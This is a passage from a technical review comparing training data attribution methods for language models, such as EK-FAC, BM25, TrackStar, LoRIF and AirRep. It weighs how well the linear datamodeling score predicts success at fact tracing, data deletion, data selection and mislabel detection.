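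The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Only 16 of the questions were the same for both models, and the larger model's questions were more obscure (one asked when Yale's Beinecke Library opened), so its lower figure may not contradict the trend that Chang and colleagues found. For questions that required mathematical reasoning, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The top documents for those questions often showed how to do a similar calculation.

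The factual figures may underestimate EK-FAC. Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the pretraining data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. If the best source wasn't in the sample, no method could have found it. They also didn't run BM25 on the same questions. Some of the documents they found gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, and a search for English words could easily miss those documents.

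They checked the method by deleting data and retraining, not with the LDS. Removing influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset reduced accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension more than removing random examples or those with similar gradients. This supports using EK-FAC to find responsible documents, but the test used fine-tuning data and didn't involve the factual questions.

### When shared words are less help

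The fact-tracing test in *DATE-LM* makes sources harder to find by matching words, because its planted errors name a related entity, such as Google instead of Microsoft. The table gives recall in the top 50 and MRR for three models.

| Method | Recall, Pythia-1B | Recall, Llama 3.2 1B | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama 3.2 1B | MRR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
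| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf (a cheaper influence function) | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 0.765 | 0.785 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 0.766 | 0.881 | – |

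BM25 had the lowest recall on both smaller models, but on Pythia-1B its MRR was slightly higher than those of Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC. On the eight-billion-parameter model, BM25 scored well above Grad-Dot on both measures. DataInf and EK-FAC needed too much computation to run on that model.

The table only partly supports *DATE-LM*'s claim that attribution methods are consistently better than the simpler baselines. On the largest model, gradient similarity and representation similarity were practically tied. On Llama 3.2 1B, representation similarity had higher recall than Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC.

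Which method does best also depends on the measure. On Llama 3.2 1B, EK-FAC had the best MRR but found fewer of the planted examples than gradient similarity did. On the largest model, LESS nearly always ranked a planted example first, but its top 50 left out about half of them. LESS might therefore suit someone who wants to see one example of the problem on that model, but gradient or representation similarity would be better for finding all the bad examples to delete.

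*DATE-LM* reports no LDS results, but it includes a removal test in which attribution methods found the examples whose deletion most changed the models' factual answers.

Gradient methods compare better with word-overlap search on FTRACE-SYNTH and *DATE-LM* than on FTRACE-TREX. Both datasets make word matching less reliable than FTRACE-TREX does. They also use facts that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining, so the planted documents are very likely to be the responsible ones. Either difference could explain the result. Testing on new facts in familiar wording would help show which difference matters. If BM25 did better there, its success on real facts would probably come mainly from shared words. If gradient methods did better, their failures elsewhere would probably come from the model having learned the facts from other documents.

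### Checking a claim, correcting an error or paying a source

For someone checking a claim, MRR and the top-ten rate are the most relevant results, and a method's LDS hardly matters. In the C4 search, BM25 found a supporting passage in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. BM25 also avoids computing and storing a gradient for every passage, and TrackStar's stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. A person checking a claim can also search outside the training data, where attribution methods don't apply.

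Removal tests are more relevant for someone correcting an error by deleting data. The results favour methods that use the model, but deleting the data these methods choose may not correct the error completely. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the model still gave most of the answers after the data TRAK chose was deleted.

There may also be no false statement to delete. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers from their model. In only 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages stated the wrong answer. Many of these weren't really errors. For example, the model gave "actor" as Ricky Gervais's occupation, while the dataset accepted only "comedian". Most of the real errors seem to have been guesses from partial information, such as a familiar name.

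A developer could instead correct the model by training it on more text, which is closer to what the tail-patch score measures. For facts that the model got wrong, one training step on a text chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by 1.42% on average, compared with 1.10% for a labelled supporting sentence and 0.66% for a text chosen by BM25. But the score measures only the effect on that answer. Training on a text that makes "Dutch" a more likely answer in general might correct the model about one writer's native language and make it wrong about another's. A sentence that states the fact is probably safer to train on, even though its immediate effect is smaller.

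The right basis for paying publishers depends on what the buyer wants to reward. Searching for supporting text is reasonable if the buyer pays publishers for stating the facts that a model repeats. If the buyer pays them for what their text contributed to the model, a grammar example about Bulgarians might deserve a share of the payment for an answer about Koreans, even though BM25 would never find that example.

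A buyer can't determine how much to pay from MRR or the tail-patch score, or from TrackStar's scores, because TrackStar scales gradients to unit length and so discards the size of each document's effect. A more suitable test would treat each publisher's whole collection as one unit, retrain a small model on random halves of the publishers, and compare the results with the attribution scores. An LDS from this test would show whether the scores predict which combinations of publishers help the model most. The buyer would still need to check effect sizes separately, because doubling every score would double the payments without changing the LDS.

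## Whether the tests rank methods in the same order

Someone choosing an attribution method would like the one with the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) to also be the most useful. Few studies can check this, because it requires both LDS and task results for several methods on the same model. In the label-detection test by Deng and colleagues, which covered eight methods, the method with the highest LDS also performed best, but the LDS was little help in ranking the other seven. Most other comparisons cover only two to four methods.

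### Training on the top-ranked examples

The closest agreement comes from *LoRIF*, which introduces a method of the same name. LoRIF stores gradients more compactly than LoGra does, so it can keep more detail in the same space. The table gives each method's best LDS on GPT-2-small, along with tail-patch scores for OLMo-3-7B, a model too large to retrain many times.

| Method | LDS, GPT-2-small | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B |
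|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | – |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.99% |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 0.55% |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | – |
| Grad-Dot | 0.058 | 0.41% |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.14% |

The four methods with results on both tests rank in the same order on each, although the results come from different models. On GPT-2-small, the tail-patch score rose almost linearly with the LDS for all methods except representation similarity.

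The researchers suspect that representation similarity misses the examples that would change the parameters most. Two texts can produce nearly identical activations even when the model already predicts one of them with near certainty. That text's gradient is close to zero, so another training step on it would barely change the parameters. A gradient method would give it a low score, but representation similarity could still rank it first.

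The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its points are the same method at different levels of compression. LoGra's LDS ranges from 0.137 to 0.312 as compression decreases. More accurate gradients should improve both scores, so the line partly shows that better settings help on both tests, which is less useful for choosing between methods.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* gives exact figures for both tests on GPT-2-small, trained on the same Wikipedia text. The tail-patch step uses the top 128 examples together. The paper also proposes improving each method by learning a weight for each group of parameters, such as a layer. A higher weight makes that group's gradients count more. The weights are learned from the method's own scores, without any retraining.

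| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score | LDS with weights | Tail-patch score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54% | 0.183 | 6.09% |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77% | 0.146 | 7.88% |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 6.34% | 0.129 | 6.54% |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 4.66% | 0.092 | 5.60% |

EK-FAC has the highest LDS but comes third on the tail-patch score, with or without the weights. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.4. Two random orderings of four methods would agree at least that well 37.5% of the time. This weak agreement depends on TracIn, which comes last on both tests. Without the weights, the linear correlation is 0.50 for all four methods and −0.52 if we leave TracIn out.

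Yet the learned weights raised both scores for every method, and raised them more for TracIn and EK-FAC than for TRAK and LoGra. In this experiment, the LDS was a better guide to whether a change had improved a method than to which method was best.

EK-FAC's third place may be partly due to its implementation. The weighting experiment used the version in LoGra's code, which had an LDS of 0.151, while *LoRIF* reports 0.394 for EK-FAC with the same dataset, number of queries and kind of model. A more accurate version might also do better on the tail-patch score.

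Both tests measure effects on the model, so even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show that a method with a high LDS finds supporting documents. In the OLMo experiment, a language model rated how relevant each method's top example was to the query, on a scale from 1 to 5. Over 1,000 queries, the average was 3.04 for LoRIF, 2.83 for representation similarity and 2.49 for LoGra. LoGra's tail-patch score was nearly four times that of representation similarity, but its top examples were rated less relevant. Chang and colleagues found a similar split between BM25 and TrackStar.

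*LoRIF* also describes an example that seems influential without resembling the queries. In one conversation in OLMo's fine-tuning data, the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory speech the user asked for. LoRIF and LoGra both ranked this conversation first for many queries on sensitive subjects, such as the effects of verbal abuse. Representation similarity did not retrieve it. The model may have learned from it to add a disclaimer and then comply. But gradient methods sometimes rank the same few examples highly for many unrelated queries, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without this conversation to check its influence.

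### Deleting the top-ranked examples

The same researchers compared LoRIF and LoGra on GPT-2-small. For each of ten queries, they deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model with three random seeds, and measured how much the perplexity of the query text rose. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

| Examples deleted | Rise with LoRIF | Rise with LoGra | Difference (95% interval) |
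|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| 1% | 2.87 | 2.77 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| 10% | 7.87 | 7.63 | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) |
| 25% | 13.11 | 12.71 | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) |

LoRIF's LDS is 0.03 higher than LoGra's, a difference outside the error margins. But LoRIF is clearly better in the deletion test only when a quarter of the data is removed. When 128 examples are removed, it has no detectable advantage, although ten queries are too few to rule out a small one.

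The difference was clearer among the lowest-ranked examples, which the methods scored as making the query text harder to predict. Deleting the lowest-ranked 1% reduced perplexity by 0.68 with LoRIF and 0.60 with LoGra. The two methods also kept their order in a leave-one-out test. The researchers chose 50 examples at random from a set of 1,024 and trained the model without each one in turn, using 50 seeds to average out noise. The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

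A much larger difference in LDS might matter more, as it seemed to for SOURCE in the removal tests on classifiers. MAGIC would be a natural test of this, since its LDS on GPT-2 is close to 1. Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a seven-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned mostly on biosecurity text. When they filtered out the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential and retrained the model, its loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10%.

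This is good evidence that MAGIC's scores are useful for choosing deletions as well as for predicting the effects of random ones. But the experiment compared MAGIC only with random filtering, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit EK-FAC or gradient similarity could have provided with much less computation.

### Finding wrong labels

The parameter-weighting experiments also included two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, trained on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For the detection test, the researchers mislabeled 10% of the pictures, ranked all the pictures by self-influence and computed the AUC.

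| Method | LDS, ResNet-18 | AUC, ResNet-18 | LDS, ViT-B/16 | AUC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.114 | 0.544 | 0.097 | 0.713 |
| TRAK | 0.169 | 0.597 | 0.148 | 0.801 |
| TracIn with weights | 0.239 | 0.615 | 0.176 | 0.836 |
| TRAK with weights | 0.233 | 0.677 | 0.167 | 0.835 |

The two tests agree better than one might expect, given that the LDS doesn't evaluate self-influence. The weights probably improve both results by reducing the contribution of layers whose gradients are mostly noise. But the two weighted methods have almost the same LDS on ResNet-18, even though TRAK is clearly better at finding the wrong labels.

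The LDS also doesn't predict which classifier the methods will work better on. Every method had a lower LDS on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-18, but detected wrong labels much better on ViT-B/16. Detection can therefore be good on one model with an LDS of 0.15 and poor on another with an LDS of 0.24.

### An encoder trained to predict retraining

Text embeddings usually have a low LDS, but this may be because nobody trained them to predict the results of retraining. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder, AirRep, to do this. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 10,000 random subsets of data and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained a small existing text encoder to give a higher score to whichever of two subsets had produced the lower loss. This is close to training on the LDS itself, although they evaluated the encoder on different data.

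The training raised the average LDS over four datasets from 0.077 for the original embeddings to 0.262 for AirRep, compared with 0.185 for LoGra. Comparing texts therefore doesn't have to produce a low LDS. The original encoder scored low because it compared texts in ways that had little to do with their effect on the model.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked training examples had the same label as the query. For FLAN, the label was the type of task. For Tulu, a mixture of instruction data, it was the source dataset, and for SafeRLHF, it was whether the answer was safe. The two versions of LoGra differ in how much they compress the gradients.

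| Method | LDS, FLAN | Right task | LDS, Tulu | Right source | LDS, SafeRLHF | Right safety label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.211 | 86.4% | 0.151 | 88.2% | 0.461 | 87.2% |
| LoGra, less compressed | 0.198 | 85.4% | 0.149 | 86.0% | 0.268 | 83.2% |
| LoGra, more compressed | 0.133 | 71.6% | 0.102 | 76.6% | 0.248 | 78.0% |
| Original text embeddings | 0.009 | 50.6% | 0.011 | 76.6% | 0.268 | 90.6% |

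The two tests rank the methods in exactly the same order on FLAN. On Tulu, the original embeddings barely predict retraining, yet they identify the source as often as the more compressed LoGra does. On SafeRLHF, training the encoder raised its LDS by 0.19, but it matched safety labels on 17 fewer of the 500 queries. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep did worse because its training conversations contained no harmful content.

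Their other test was data selection. For each of 66 FLAN tasks, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 examples each method ranked highest and scored its answers. The gradient methods LoGra and LESS did better than the original embeddings and a word-frequency search. AirRep did about as well as the gradient methods, even though its LDS on FLAN was well above LoGra's (0.211, against 0.133 for the compressed version of LoGra used in this test).

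The embeddings and the word-frequency search still beat random selection, even though their LDS scores on FLAN were only 0.009 and 0.025, respectively. But they did very poorly on some tasks. One of these tasks is to judge whether two sentences made of mostly the same words also mean the same thing, so shared words help little in choosing examples for it. With the smallest model, the score on this task was 91 for LoGra, 83 for AirRep, 63 for the embeddings and 53 for random selection.

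AirRep's lead on the LDS may have had little effect on selection because part of that lead comes from how it combines scores. The other methods add up the scores in a subset, while AirRep gives extra weight to the examples with the strongest scores. A version of AirRep trained to take a plain average had an LDS of 0.198, only slightly higher than LoGra's 0.185. The extra weighting helps predict the effect of a whole subset but matters less for choosing individual examples from a ranking.

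AirRep trains an encoder on the retraining results of one model. The encoder takes only text as input, so if it is reused for another model, it gives the same scores. To capture what is peculiar to the other model, a developer would have to train it again on that model's results. Even so, an encoder trained on results from the half-billion-parameter model predicted the results of retraining well for larger models from the same family and for a small Llama model. Much of what the LDS measures on these datasets therefore seems to be common to different models.

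### How far influence and word overlap agree

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, directly compare the document rankings that BM25 and EK-FAC produce. For each of six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, they used both methods to rank 100,000 documents for 100 prompts, each joined to that model's answer.

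On OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC and BM25 shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. EK-FAC placed 34% of BM25's top 100 in its own top 1,000, while BM25 placed 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 in its top 1,000. For a question about opening locked doors, an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, ranked third under BM25 and 9,772nd under EK-FAC.

When Anders and colleagues used plain gradient products (Grad-Dot) instead of EK-FAC, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. They conclude that better estimates of influence agree more with word overlap. EK-FAC also has a much higher LDS than Grad-Dot on GPT-2-small, so a higher LDS may go with more overlap. But Grad-Dot tends to favour documents with large gradients whatever the query, which would reduce its agreement with almost any other ranking.

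Anders and colleagues propose using BM25 to find candidates and EK-FAC to rank them. This would save a lot of computation, because EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 GPUs for OLMo2-1B. But a list of 1,000 BM25 candidates would leave out 72% of EK-FAC's top 100. That might not matter to someone looking for supporting text, but it could be serious for someone looking for responsible documents. Overlap alone can't show which ranking is more useful, because neither is known to be correct.

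Quirke and colleagues offer a recall test as a substitute for the LDS, and it measures more directly whether a method finds supporting documents. Their software generates synthetic facts and checks how highly an attribution method ranks the documents that logically entail each one. But they report no recall figures for MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar, the four methods whose LDS they measured, so it is unclear whether the recall test would rank them in the same order as the LDS does. GPT-2 is small enough for researchers to run both tests on it and compare the rankings.

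### The best and worst methods in each comparison

A high LDS could be a poor predictor that a method will find the responsible documents, even if a low LDS reliably predicts failure. The paired results that cover at least four methods or settings, with exact figures for each, allow a rough check.

| Test | Settings compared | Is the highest LDS also the best at the task? | Is the lowest LDS also the worst at the task? |
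|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch score, GPT-2-small | 8 | No | Yes |
| Wrong labels, ResNet-18 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Wrong labels, ViT-B/16 | 4 | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| Task type, FLAN | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Source, Tulu | 4 | Yes | Tied for worst |
| Safety label, SafeRLHF | 4 | No | Yes |

The setting with the highest LDS performed best on the task in three of the six comparisons and second best in two. In the sixth, EK-FAC had the highest LDS but came fifth of eight on the tail-patch score, even with learned weights. The setting with the lowest LDS was always worst or tied for worst. These results suggest that a low LDS predicts poor task performance more reliably than a high LDS predicts good performance.

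The six comparisons come from only two papers and reuse the same methods, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The methods are also closely related. TRAK, LoGra and EK-FAC all approximate influence functions, and AirRep began as the text encoder it is compared with. Related methods can share errors that neither test reveals. The error margins in these papers mostly reflect the choice of queries, so they don't show how the results would change with a different set of methods.

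Tuning could also affect the order. *LoRIF* used LDS results on GPT-2-small to guide its compression settings, and Sun and colleagues used the version of LoGra that did best in their own evaluation. The methods might have ranked differently with settings chosen for fact tracing or label detection.

A single weak method can also make the agreement look much stronger than it is. Suppose five methods have an LDS of 0.05, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, and their scores on a task are 10, 53, 52, 51 and 50. The linear correlation is 0.99, but LDS ranks the four good methods in the reverse of their order on the task. A developer would probably have ruled out the first method already and would be choosing among the other four.

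Methods that don't use gradients are also an exception to the warning. For a gradient method, an LDS near zero suggests that compression or a poor approximation has destroyed most of the information, so the method will probably do badly at other tasks too. Text embeddings can have an LDS near zero and still recognise where an example came from, as they did on Tulu. In the tests by Li and colleagues, representation similarity was the best method for finding harmful examples, although its LDS on other models is usually very low. A low LDS is therefore a reason to try a different gradient method, but not to exclude similarity search from the comparison.
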